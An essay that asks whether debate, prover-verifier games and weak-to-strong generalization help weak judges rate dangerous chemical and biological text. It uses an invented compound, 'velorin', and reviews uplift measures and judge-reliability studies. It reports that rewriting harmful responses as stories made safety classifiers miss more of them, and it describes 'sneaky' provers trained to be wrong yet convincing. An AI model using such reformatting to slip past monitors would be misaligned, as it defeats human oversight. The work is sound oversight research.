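# Whether debate, prover-verifier and weak-to-strong findings apply to judging dangerous technical content

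## The question and the methods it concerns

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker judge can supervise work it cannot check on its own. The judge may be a person or a small AI model, and the work usually comes from a more capable model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Since 2018 researchers have proposed several methods, including debate between two systems, prover-verifier games and weak-to-strong generalization. They have tested these methods almost entirely on questions with a known right answer, such as what happened in a story or whether a program works. AI developers also need verdicts on whether a technical text would help someone cause serious harm, and the judges often lack the expertise to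 tell.

In an invented example, a contractor who reviews model outputs has to mark a page of advanced chemistry as dangerous or not dangerous. The page gives nine steps for making "velorin", a compound that does not exist, with temperatures, solvents and a warning about moisture. The contractor last studied chemistry at school. A second page is the same except that steps four and seven are swapped, so anyone who followed it would end up with a flask of brown water. A chemist could tell that only the first procedure works, but the contractor could not, and a small model in the contractor's place might do no better. Even a judge who knew which page worked would still have to find out what velorin does and whether a reader could have found the recipe in a library anyway.

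A judge in this position tends to go by how the text looks. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of misuse risks across twelve scientific disciplines, reports that existing automated harm judges lack expertise in specialist science and fall back on surface cues. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that model judges were unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated domains such as finance, but better at spotting overt harms such as violence. Although finance differs from chemistry, a harmful text in either field can look ordinary to an outsider.

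### Where developers use verdicts on danger

The contractor's mark may end up shaping a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate well; in the variant with AI feedback, another model does the rating. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, described the version that OpenAI used for GPT-5. A reward model gives each response a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the response earns their product:

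*r = h × s*

For requests that touch on wrongdoing, safety under the policy depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. A detailed, dangerous answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0 gets a reward of 0. If the reward model fails to recognise the danger and sets *s* to 1, the same answer gets 0.9, and training makes the model more likely to write similar answers. The opposite mistake, giving a low *s* to scrambled nonsense or harmless chemistry, trains the model to withhold harmless material. Both consequences are inferences from the formula; Yuan and colleagues did not measure them.

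Filters also have to judge content, at much higher volume. In the production system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, a low-compute first stage scores each exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, which the developers fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A filter has to run on little compute, so the judge may well know less than the model whose answers it reads.

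Before a model is released, the verdict concerns the whole model rather than a single page. Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches "CB-2" if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. In September 2026 the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The judgment depends heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, pointed out that these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

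Expert time was always scarce, and the problem is pressing because models keep improving while the experts stay roughly as they were. In June 2026, Anthropic had already called its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) predicted a similar problem with software in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, writing that if a superhuman model writes a million lines of complicated code, people will not be able to tell reliably whether it is safe or dangerous to run. These judgments now matter a great deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and on how they test them. The same day, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of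 advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

### Hazardous content, uplift and the expertise gap

*Hazardous technical content* means technical text that would help some readers cause serious harm. A page can meet this definition even if it is useless to a beginner, because it may supply the one piece of information a trained chemist lacks.

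*Uplift* is how much a text raises a reader's chance of causing harm above what the reader could do without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, defined it for whole models as the added ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and proposed measuring it as a ratio:

*U = (performance of people with the AI) ÷ (performance of people without it)*

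Suppose 4 people in 100 can complete some harmless stand-in task with a library and a search engine, and 20 in 100 can do it when they also have the model. Then *U* is 5. If nobody could do the task unaided, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. *U* doesn't measure the absolute increase, so a rise from one success in a million attempts to five in a million also gives a *U* of 5, though it adds far fewer successes per attempt.

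The meaning of "uplift" varies, and in research on human performance it covers any measurable gain from AI, harmful or not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Companies still use the word in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose thresholds refer to "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, and criticizes the developer for not specifying how much uplift is material. A judge applying such a standard has to know the public literature as well as the content being judged.

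The *judge* is the person or model that gives the verdict on a text. The *expertise gap* is the difference in relevant technical knowledge between the judge and the system that produced the text or argues about it. In the velorin case the gap is wide, and showing the contractor more of the page does not narrow it.

### Four ways to help or train with a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems receive a question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements until a judge picks a winner. Because one system wins only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an express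 service takes two weeks. The judge has to settle only the final point in dispute, not every argument about holidays. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper describes as an empirical matter in any given setting.

Some later experiments replace the second debater with a *critic*, which looks for faults in an answer or, when the judgment is about harm, for danger in a text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate in which a proposer offers a solution and the critic may agree or disagree with it.

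*Consultancy* is the comparison condition for debate. A single system argues for one answer, and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with a consultant who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, as a worst-case model of training on human feedback. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend its own answer instead, which makes the comparison fairer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people already use this arrangement when they question one chatbot and then decide whether to accept its answer.

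A *prover-verifier game* trains a system to write output that a weaker system can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large model, the *prover*, writes solutions to problems, and a small model, the *verifier*, estimates whether each is correct. The prover is rewarded in its "helpful" role for solutions that are right and convincing, and in its "sneaky" role for solutions that are wrong and convincing. Over successive rounds, the verifier learns to tell them apart. The aim is to improve *legibility*, which is how easily a weaker reader can check a solution or argument. Which problems allow provable guarantees for such games is still an open question, and it is included in *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute.

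*Weak-to-strong generalization* involves no argument at all. Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The larger model often outperformed its teacher. Their explanation was that a strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so that the weak labels only need to draw it out. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

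*PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher)*

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and a strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

### Scoring against a known answer

To test whether a method helped a weak judge, researchers need a way to tell when the judge was right. The usual design is called *sandwiching*. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, without help from experts, who grade the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues gave the example of people with no medical training seeking sound medical advice from a language model. In their own experiment, they simplified the design by replacing the experts with multiple-choice questions that already had answer labels.

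Other founding experiments also relied on answers that somebody already knew. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over which handwritten digit an image showed, while a judge saw only four or six of its pixels. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Michael (2024) said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that reading comprehension is popular because repeatable test settings are hard to find, and someone who has read the story can stand in for the expert and someone who hasn't for the layperson. Kirchner and colleagues used school mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. Burns and colleagues used language-classification datasets, chess puzzles and a set of human preferences between chatbot replies. Their method worked worst on the preference data, which are the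 closest of these to a judgment about danger.

Later work has covered more subjects but still measures accuracy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added mathematics, coding, logic and questions that involve images. Elasky and colleagues used programming contest problems, where test cases determine whether a solution works, and visual puzzles with exactly one correct grid. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) also measures accuracy.

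Some of these methods depend on a known answer more than others. A debate can take place without one, and only the experimenter needs it afterwards, to check the judge's verdict. The prover-verifier game needs it to run, because rewarding a prover for being wrong and convincing requires knowing which solutions are wrong.

### Two questions about danger

One question is whether these results hold when the judge has to decide if a text is dangerous. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised an early version of it, asking whether debate's central assumption holds outside "domains of easily fact-checkable statements". Elasky and colleagues describe the transfer of their own findings to fields where no program can check the answer as a hypothesis for further work. The velorin page shows one reason to doubt that the results would hold. If one debater tells the contractor that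 step five would fail and the other insists that it would work, the contractor still has to judge a technical claim, though a narrower one. Debate helps only if it reaches something the contractor *can* check. Irving and colleagues thought this possible in mathematics, where a layperson can sometimes follow the logic of a step without understanding its terms, but they worried about arguments that rest on concepts the judge cannot grasp. There is also no answer key listing which pages of chemistry are dangerous. Expert opinion is the usual substitute, and a model judge may match it only in part. The judge in *FUSE* (2026) ranked responses much as three chemical and biological safety experts did, but gave systematically higher scores.

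The other question is whether the arguing itself does harm. A debater who quotes the decisive line of a short story reveals nothing harmful. But a critic who wants to convince the contractor that the velorin page works has reason to explain why it works, and perhaps how to get past its weakest step. That explanation could be more useful to a would-be poisoner than the page itself. The argument would then create an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Irving and colleagues touched on this in 2018, when they suggested that a debater could warn of the risks in a long answer while most of it stayed hidden from the judge. The debater would still have to reveal enough to convince the judge.

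## How dangerousness differs from correctness

A teacher marking a sum only has to decide whether the answer is right. A judge deciding whether a text is dangerous has to answer at least five questions: whether the procedure works, what the text adds to what readers can already get, who could use it, how severe the harm would be, and how much added harm is too much. The contractor with the velorin page could answer four of these correctly and still reach the wrong verdict because of a mistake on the fifth.

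Biologists have had a similar list since 2007, when the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) wrote questions for scientists and reviewers deciding how to publish research that someone could misuse. According to NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, they should consider whether the information is new, whether someone misusing it would need other information and could get it, how much skill and equipment misuse would take, how many people, animals or plants it might affect, whether countermeasures exist, and how soon the threat might arise. They should then weigh the risks against the benefits. The list does not include whether the findings are true, presumably because peer reviewers already check that.

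### The parts of the verdict

Whether the procedure works is a question of correctness, which a chemist could settle by following the nine steps in a laboratory. The result would not depend on who else had read the page or what the local library holds, and it would not answer any of the other questions.

What the text adds depends on the baseline, meaning what readers could do without it. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a state law on advanced AI models, excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats uses a fixed date, comparing the model with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's safety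 policy. If someone posted the velorin recipe on an ordinary website in 2024, a model that repeats it adds nothing under the Californian wording but could add a good deal under OpenAI's.

A changing baseline creates its own problems. Suppose readers succeed 2% of the time with a search engine, and each of five successive models adds one percentage point. Each model looks like a small increase over the previous one, but readers using the fifth succeed 7% of the time, up from 2% with the search engine. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this comparison a slippery slope when developers apply it to their own open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies include their rivals' future models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

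The case for measuring against a baseline is still strong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a model adds little risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and reports that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically. Defences belong in the comparison too, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argues that estimates of added risk should anticipate how defences will change in response.

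The same page can help one reader but not another. OpenAI's threshold concerns "novice" actors, people with a basic relevant technical background, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that industry thresholds often don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. It warns that companies may underestimate risk if their tests leave out expert attackers.

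Severity is partly a matter of fact, since a poison injures some number of people, but the cut-offs differ widely. Senate Bill 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it set this threshold high on purpose and that its safeguards also address lesser harms. A velorin attack that seriously injured 400 people would meet the bill's cut-off but not OpenAI's.

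Then someone has to decide how much added harm is too much, and that decision may change. In May 2026 a new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) revised the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Such a revision can change the right verdict on a model or text that has stayed the same. The verdict also need not be yes or no, since NSABB's options include publishing with added context, removing technical details, delaying publication, and limiting who may read the work. A filter or reward model usually has to reduce all this to one score.

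### A formula for danger

The parts fit together in one line:

*danger = Σ (p₁ − p₀) × H*

The sum runs over readers. For each reader, *p₁* is the chance that they cause the harm with the text, *p₀* is the chance without it, and *H* is the size of the harm. The bracketed term is the text's uplift for that reader. Soundness mostly affects *p₁*, availability affects *p₀*, and the reader's skill affects both. A text counts as dangerous if the total exceeds the threshold.

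Most of this is ordinary risk analysis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) starts from safety standards that define risk by the probability and severity of harm. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a set period, and concludes that risk is not a property of a model in isolation. Subtracting *p₀* is also standard in newer work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates risk first without language models and then with them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this separately for scenarios such as phishing and espionage, each with its own class of attacker, which is close to summing over readers. Applying the formula to a single page of text extends these methods.

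In a hypothetical case, a thousand would-be poisoners read each of two texts about velorin, and each successful poisoning injures ten people. The first text is alarming but contains only widely known information, while the second is dull but fills a gap in what people know.

| | Alarming, widely known | Dull, fills a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the text | 2.0% | 2% |
| Chance of success with it | 2.1% | 5% |
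| Extra successes among 1,000 readers | 1 | 30 |
| Extra injuries | 10 | 300 |

The dull text does thirty times as much harm. An average also doesn't show which readers benefit. Suppose 900 of the readers are beginners who fail with or without the dull text, and 100 are trained chemists whose chance of success rises from 20% to 50%. The overall success rate still rises from 2% to 5%. A judge who imagines a beginner using the text would mark it harmless, which is right for the 900 beginners but wrong for the 100 chemists.

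The formula uses a difference where Vaccaro and colleagues used a ratio. By their measure, the first text has an uplift of 1.05 and the second 2.5. They suggest planning experiments around the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. An experiment designed to detect a ratio of 5 could easily miss the dull text. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also recommends stating added risk in absolute terms.

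The formula also multiplies its terms, whereas *FUSE*, the evaluation framework whose model judge scored higher than the experts, adds four marks, each out of 25: completeness, ease of carrying out the procedure, accessibility of resources, and going beyond public documents. A complete, easy and entirely public recipe could score 75 out of 100 on *FUSE* but close to zero in the formula, because *p₁* and *p₀* are nearly the same. *FUSE* presents its totals as rubric points, not as probabilities of real harm, but someone who used them to decide what to block would block a lot of material already available in libraries.

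Nobody knows these chances exactly for a real text, and experts' estimates differ. The formula is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. Two judges who agree about the chemistry and everything else except *p₀* can reach opposite verdicts on the velorin page.

### Four cases

A page called "Poison a town with velorin" might give nine correct steps copied from a textbook in most university libraries. The page is alarming, but its uplift is only 0.1 points (left-hand column). If nobody had ever published the steps, the same page might raise the chance of success from 2% to 20%. A judge cannot distinguish these two cases by studying the page, because its tone and chemistry are the same in both.

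A supplier's data sheet might list drying times for a white powder. The sheet is accurate, and so dull that the contractor would pass it after reading one line. But most attempts at velorin fail at step five because the powder is damp, and no other source gives the right drying time, so the sheet belongs in the right-hand column. A correctness check would not catch it either, because all its numbers are right and it never mentions velorin.

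The velorin page with steps four and seven swapped is unsound, and a lurid title would also make it alarming. Anyone who trusts it gets brown water and loses a month. If that lowers the chance of success from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives a negative number. A judge that goes by appearance would still block the page. There may be other reasons to block it, because NSABB also lists public panic and sensationalism as considerations, and a false recipe can frighten people as much as a true one. But that harm comes from people's reaction to the text, not from anyone following it.

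The hardest case is a true fragment that is harmless alone. Suppose one page names a cleaning fluid that dissolves velorin's starting material, and another describes a filter that removes the residue. A reader with neither page, or only one, succeeds 2% of the time, while a reader with both succeeds 6% of the time. Judged separately, each page has an uplift of zero. Once one is public, though, the other adds four percentage points, so the verdict on each depends on which came out first. True statements, by contrast, remain true when combined. *FUSE* mentions a related finding that individually safe steps compounded into unsafe outcomes in tests of AI agents with real tools.

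Official definitions don't clearly include or exclude this case. UCOP's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, the University of California's guide to US rules on risky research, covers knowledge that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". Whether finding the second fragment is a minor modification depends on where it is and who is looking. Fragments are also hard for debate to handle, because debate narrows a dispute to one small piece that the judge can check. Here each piece is harmless, and only the combination is dangerous.

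### Proving danger and proving safety

To call a text dangerous is to claim that there is some route by which some reader could use it to cause enough added harm. In the simplest case, one *witness* proves this claim, meaning a concrete case or route that is proof once someone shows it. To call a text safe is to claim that no such route exists, which no single example can prove. A defender can show that particular routes fail, but another might still work. If a skilled critic searches for a week and finds nothing, that is evidence of safety, and its strength depends on the critic.

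Some questions of correctness have the same structure. The claim that a program works covers every possible input, so one failing input refutes it. Experimenters get around this by fixing a set of test cases and counting a program as correct if it passes them all. However, no agreed set of test cases covers every way to misuse a page of chemistry.

Debate theory models a limited judge as a fast algorithm and sorts questions by how much help the judge needs. Questions the judge can settle alone form the class P. For questions in NP, the judge may be unable to find the answer but can quickly check a witness for "yes". Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, use the standard example of a logical formula with many true-or-false variables. A helper can prove that some setting of the variables makes the formula true by supplying one. Questions in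 co-NP have witnesses for "no" instead. For example, one working setting refutes the claim that none exists. By this analogy, "dangerous" is an NP claim and "safe" is a co-NP claim.

Irving and colleagues showed that debate can settle harder problems than those in either class. A claim followed by one rebuttal corresponds to the class Σ₂P, in which the judge decides whether some first move can withstand every reply. With many rounds, debate reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. In theory, a weak judge can therefore get the right answer about safety. One debater says the page is safe, the other names a route if there is one, and they argue about that route until the judge can settle it.

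The judge can have very little of the work to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method called cross-examination, in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and a second debater points to a single wrong step. The judge reads only the second debater's pointer and the few values needed to check that step. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits. But the second debater has to know which step is wrong, and the theory assumes debaters powerful enough to find it.

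Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can sometimes build an argument that is easy to write but infeasible to refute. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol in which the opponent picks one of the supporting sub-claims at random, with suitably chosen probabilities, and the debate continues there, so the opponent does not have to find the flaw. How well this works depends on how many sub-claims would have to be false for the conclusion to fail. If a debater claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion when fewer than half do, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported. A random pick among the papers cited as support then has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false sub-claim, and ten picks will find one about 94% of the time.

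Safety is much harder to check by random sampling. If "safe" means that all of 99 possible routes fail, one wrong judgment about a route is enough to overturn the claim. Checking one route at random finds that mistake one time in 99, and checking ten finds it about 10% of the time. The gap widens if each sub-claim breaks down into further sub-claims. With three layers, Li and colleagues' protocol needs on the order of 4³ = 64 runs when a majority of sub-claims is enough, but 99³, or nearly a million, when all of them must hold. Their protocol therefore makes a debater lose for relying on an argument this fragile. They consider this reasonable because they think an argument deserves suspicion if one wrong answer among many fuzzy human judgments can defeat it. Under this rule, a debater could lose while truthfully defending a safe page. The debater could make a less fragile claim, such as that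 most similar pages gave trained chemists no help, but that would not show that every route on this page fails.

The critic's side is easier to check, because a critic who names one route has offered one sub-claim. It is still not quite as simple as NP suggests, because showing that the velorin page works does not prove that it is dangerous. The reader might have found the same steps in a library. The full claim is that there is a working route which no public source supplies, and one library book containing that route would refute it. Because the claim has to survive such a rebuttal, "dangerous" belongs in Σ₂P. This is an inference from the formula, not a result in the published theory.

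A text can also be dangerous through many small gains, with no single route large enough to pass the threshold. Irving and colleagues described a way to debate totals, such as how many prime numbers lie below some limit. One debater gives a count for each half of the range, and the other says which half is wrong. They keep halving until one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Ten halvings would likewise isolate one reader out of 1,024, but nobody could tell by looking at that reader whether their chance of success is 2% or 5%.

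The theory also assumes that the judge lacks computing power, whereas the contractor lacks knowledge of chemistry. Lechner and colleagues argue that AI's advantage over people is likely to come less from computation than from facts about the universe that people haven't learned. A witness helps only a judge who can check it, and the contractor may be unable to check one that depends on chemistry.

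### Which parts a weak judge can settle

Technical soundness is the part of the verdict most like the questions in existing oversight experiments. Each step of a procedure works or fails regardless of what the judge thinks, and a laboratory could in principle test it. If debate or a prover-verifier game helps a weak judge decide whether a proof or a program is correct, the benefit should carry over better to judging whether a procedure works than to the other parts of the verdict. This is an inference, and the expertise gap could still make it wrong. Proving soundness also discloses more than proving any other part, because a critic may have to supply a missing detail such as a drying time.

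Debaters can discuss severity with much less risk. A critic can tell the contractor that velorin would injure about ten people per attack and that hospitals have no antidote, without saying how to make velorin. But the contractor can't check the estimate decisively, because it depends on who attacks and how well hospitals cope. The contractor can only partly check availability. A library reference proves that a recipe is public, but it also tells everyone in the debate where to find it, and a failed search doesn't prove that a recipe is secret.

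Even experts can disagree about whether someone could use a text to cause harm. In 2012 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) considered a revised paper on bird flu by the virologist Ron Fouchier. Domestic Preparedness reported that most members believed the paper held nothing of immediate or direct use to terrorists, while others believed it did. Quoting the paper could not have settled the disagreement, because both groups were reading the same data. The board recommended publication with changes.

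There is no hidden fact about the threshold for either debater to reveal. If one debater says that ten extra injuries are tolerable for a page that helps thousands of students and the other disagrees, the judge has to apply a policy or make one. A written rule helps because the debaters can at least argue about whether the page meets it.

For claims about likelihood, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. A critic could then say that the velorin page "probably" helps trained chemists without claiming certainty. But Irving and colleagues also warned that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and wrong verdicts are especially harmful if they train a model. In ordinary online learning, the learner's error rate can approach the rate of wrong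 feedback. Lechner and colleagues proved that learning from debate lacks this guarantee. In some problems, *k* wrong verdicts force at least on the order of *d × k* mistakes, where *d* is the number that the best learner would make with a perfect judge. A few misjudged thresholds or baselines could therefore cause many more mistakes.

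## How reliable expert and model verdicts on danger are

If a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes, it matters how often verdicts on danger are wrong. Danger has no answer key, so researchers score judges against other verdicts, usually from experts. That makes sense only if the experts are right about what readers could do with a text. Agreement among experts is much easier to measure than their accuracy, but experts can agree and be wrong.

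### Three experts and a model judge

*FUSE* had three experts in chemical and biological safety score the same 50 model responses for harm on its 0-to-100 scale. Their sheets did not show which model wrote each response or how the model judge had scored it. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model.

The experts agreed closely, with an *intraclass correlation* of 0.85. This statistic compares how much scores vary from text to text with how much they vary overall:

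*ICC = (variance between texts) ÷ (variance between texts + variance between experts + leftover variance)*

A value of 1 would mean that all three experts gave each text the same score. At 0.85, about 85% of the variation in scores comes from differences between the texts, and the rest comes from differences in strictness and other disagreements. The version of the correlation used here falls if one expert is stricter than the others, even when all three rank the texts identically. One expert was stricter (the three averages were 46, 44 and 36), and rescaling that expert's scores raised the correlation to 0.91.

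The experts agreed least on "innovation", the mark for how far a response goes beyond public documents and the part of the rubric closest to uplift. Two experts gave average innovation marks of 4.4 and 4.1 out of 25, while the third gave 9.8. The correlation was 0.71 for the average of all three experts' marks, which converts to about 0.45 for a single expert.

The model judge ranked the responses in roughly the same order as the experts did. Its *rank correlation* with their average score was 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the judge and the experts would agree on which of two random responses is more harmful about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 50 responses, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.38 to 0.79.

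Rank correlation ignores the size of the scores, so a judge that added 30 points to every expert's score could still get a perfect 1. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave an average score of 60.4, which was 18.4 points above the experts' 42.0. The intraclass correlation between the two, which counts such an offset as disagreement, was only 0.51. *FUSE* therefore uses the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

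Even the ranking depends somewhat on which model is the judge. When judges from five other model families rescored 360 responses, their scores had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.58 with GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini also scored responses from OpenAI's GPT models 7.9 points above the other judges' average, while the gap was 1.4 to 2.6 points for responses from other families.

### What the offset does to a threshold

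Suppose a developer decides, on expert advice, to block any text that scores 50 or more for harm, and uses the model judge to score the texts. If the judge always scored 18.4 points too high, it would block texts that the experts would score as low as 32. The developer could fix this by raising the judge's threshold to 68.4.

The trouble is that the offset was not constant. On responses that most of the experts called safe, the judge's median offset was 31.7 points. It was 25.5 on borderline responses and only 2.3 on unsafe ones. Adding these medians to three invented expert scores shows what the two thresholds would do:

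| Experts' verdict | Experts' score | Judge's score | Threshold of 50 | Threshold of 68.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20 | 51.7 | Blocks | Passes |
| Borderline | 40 | 65.5 | Blocks | Passes |
| Unsafe | 60 | 62.3 | Blocks | Passes |

The original threshold blocks the safe text, and the corrected one lets the unsafe text through. No other threshold would block the unsafe text and pass the borderline text, because the judge scores the borderline text higher. Individual scores are even less predictable. *FUSE* estimates that for about 95% of responses, the judge's score would fall between 14 points below the experts' and 50 points above it.

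GPT-4o-mini's scores were closest to the experts' on the most harmful responses. By itself, this is weak evidence that it can recognize danger, because a judge that gave every text a 60 would also agree with the experts on texts they scored 60. The rank correlation shows that GPT-4o-mini did better than that, though it may have been giving higher scores to good technical writing in general. Of the 200 questions behind the responses, 150 came from benchmarks on laboratory safety and protocols, where a complete and practical answer need not be dangerous.

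The judge is also sometimes too lenient. The same experts and judge scored 50 conversations for how well a model resisted repeated harmful requests, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. On the conversations that most experts called unsafe, the judge's median score was 46 points too high. A developer who knows that the judge "scores high" must also know what a high score means to tell whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

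### Missed errors and changes of style

A judge can also overstate the danger of a procedure by missing errors that keep it from working. A rubric that checks for keywords would give both velorin pages the same score, because swapping steps four and seven doesn't change which words appear. Kaunismaa and colleagues (January 2026) found that keyword rubrics caught only 10.5% of deliberately inserted errors, compared with 50.9% for a comparison-based grader.

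Presentation can push verdicts the other way. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four openly available safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, labelled by human annotators. Another model then rewrote each response as bullet points, a news report or a story, keeping its meaning. New human labels matched the old ones almost perfectly, so the rewriting had not changed how harmful the responses looked to people.

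Rewriting responses to read like stories changed the judges' verdicts. The judge from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original wording and 18 in the story versions. ShieldGemma went from 25 misses to 35, and WildGuard from 1 to 6. LLaMA Guard 3 missed one fewer, but it wrongly flagged 9 harmless responses instead of 6. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

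These are small models from 2024, and with 50 harmful examples, a single response moves the miss rate by two percentage points, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current judges. The experiment also used harms that human annotators could recognise in any style, but a contractor who cannot see why velorin's drying time matters when reading a data sheet will not see it in a story either. Comparing verdicts before and after rewriting is still a useful check because it needs no answer key. If a judge changes its verdict when only the style has changed, one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

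### What developers should disclose about graders

Readers of a safety report can allow for such errors only if they know who or what did the grading. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report chemical and biological benchmark results. Under this standard, developers who use human graders should describe the graders and the grading process, and state how far the graders agreed. Developers who use a model as the grader should name it, describe any modifications and the grading process, and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models. Developers should also report how the grading criteria were developed and whether there were notable disagreements over what the results meant.

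Some of these details could help someone misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show such details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

The comparison with human graders matters most here. Without it, a reader of *FUSE* would see an average harm score of 60 and have no reason to suspect that experts would have given 42. But the standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a developer could meet every grading requirement with graders who agree with each other and are all wrong. Detecting that error requires comparing their verdicts with what people can actually do.

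### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of summer 2025, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers used a stand-in virus not known to cause disease, and gave participants goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

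The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) succeeded, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without them, a gap just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, using a statistical model of all five tasks that they fitted after the results were in. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the language models lowered success, to 2.62.

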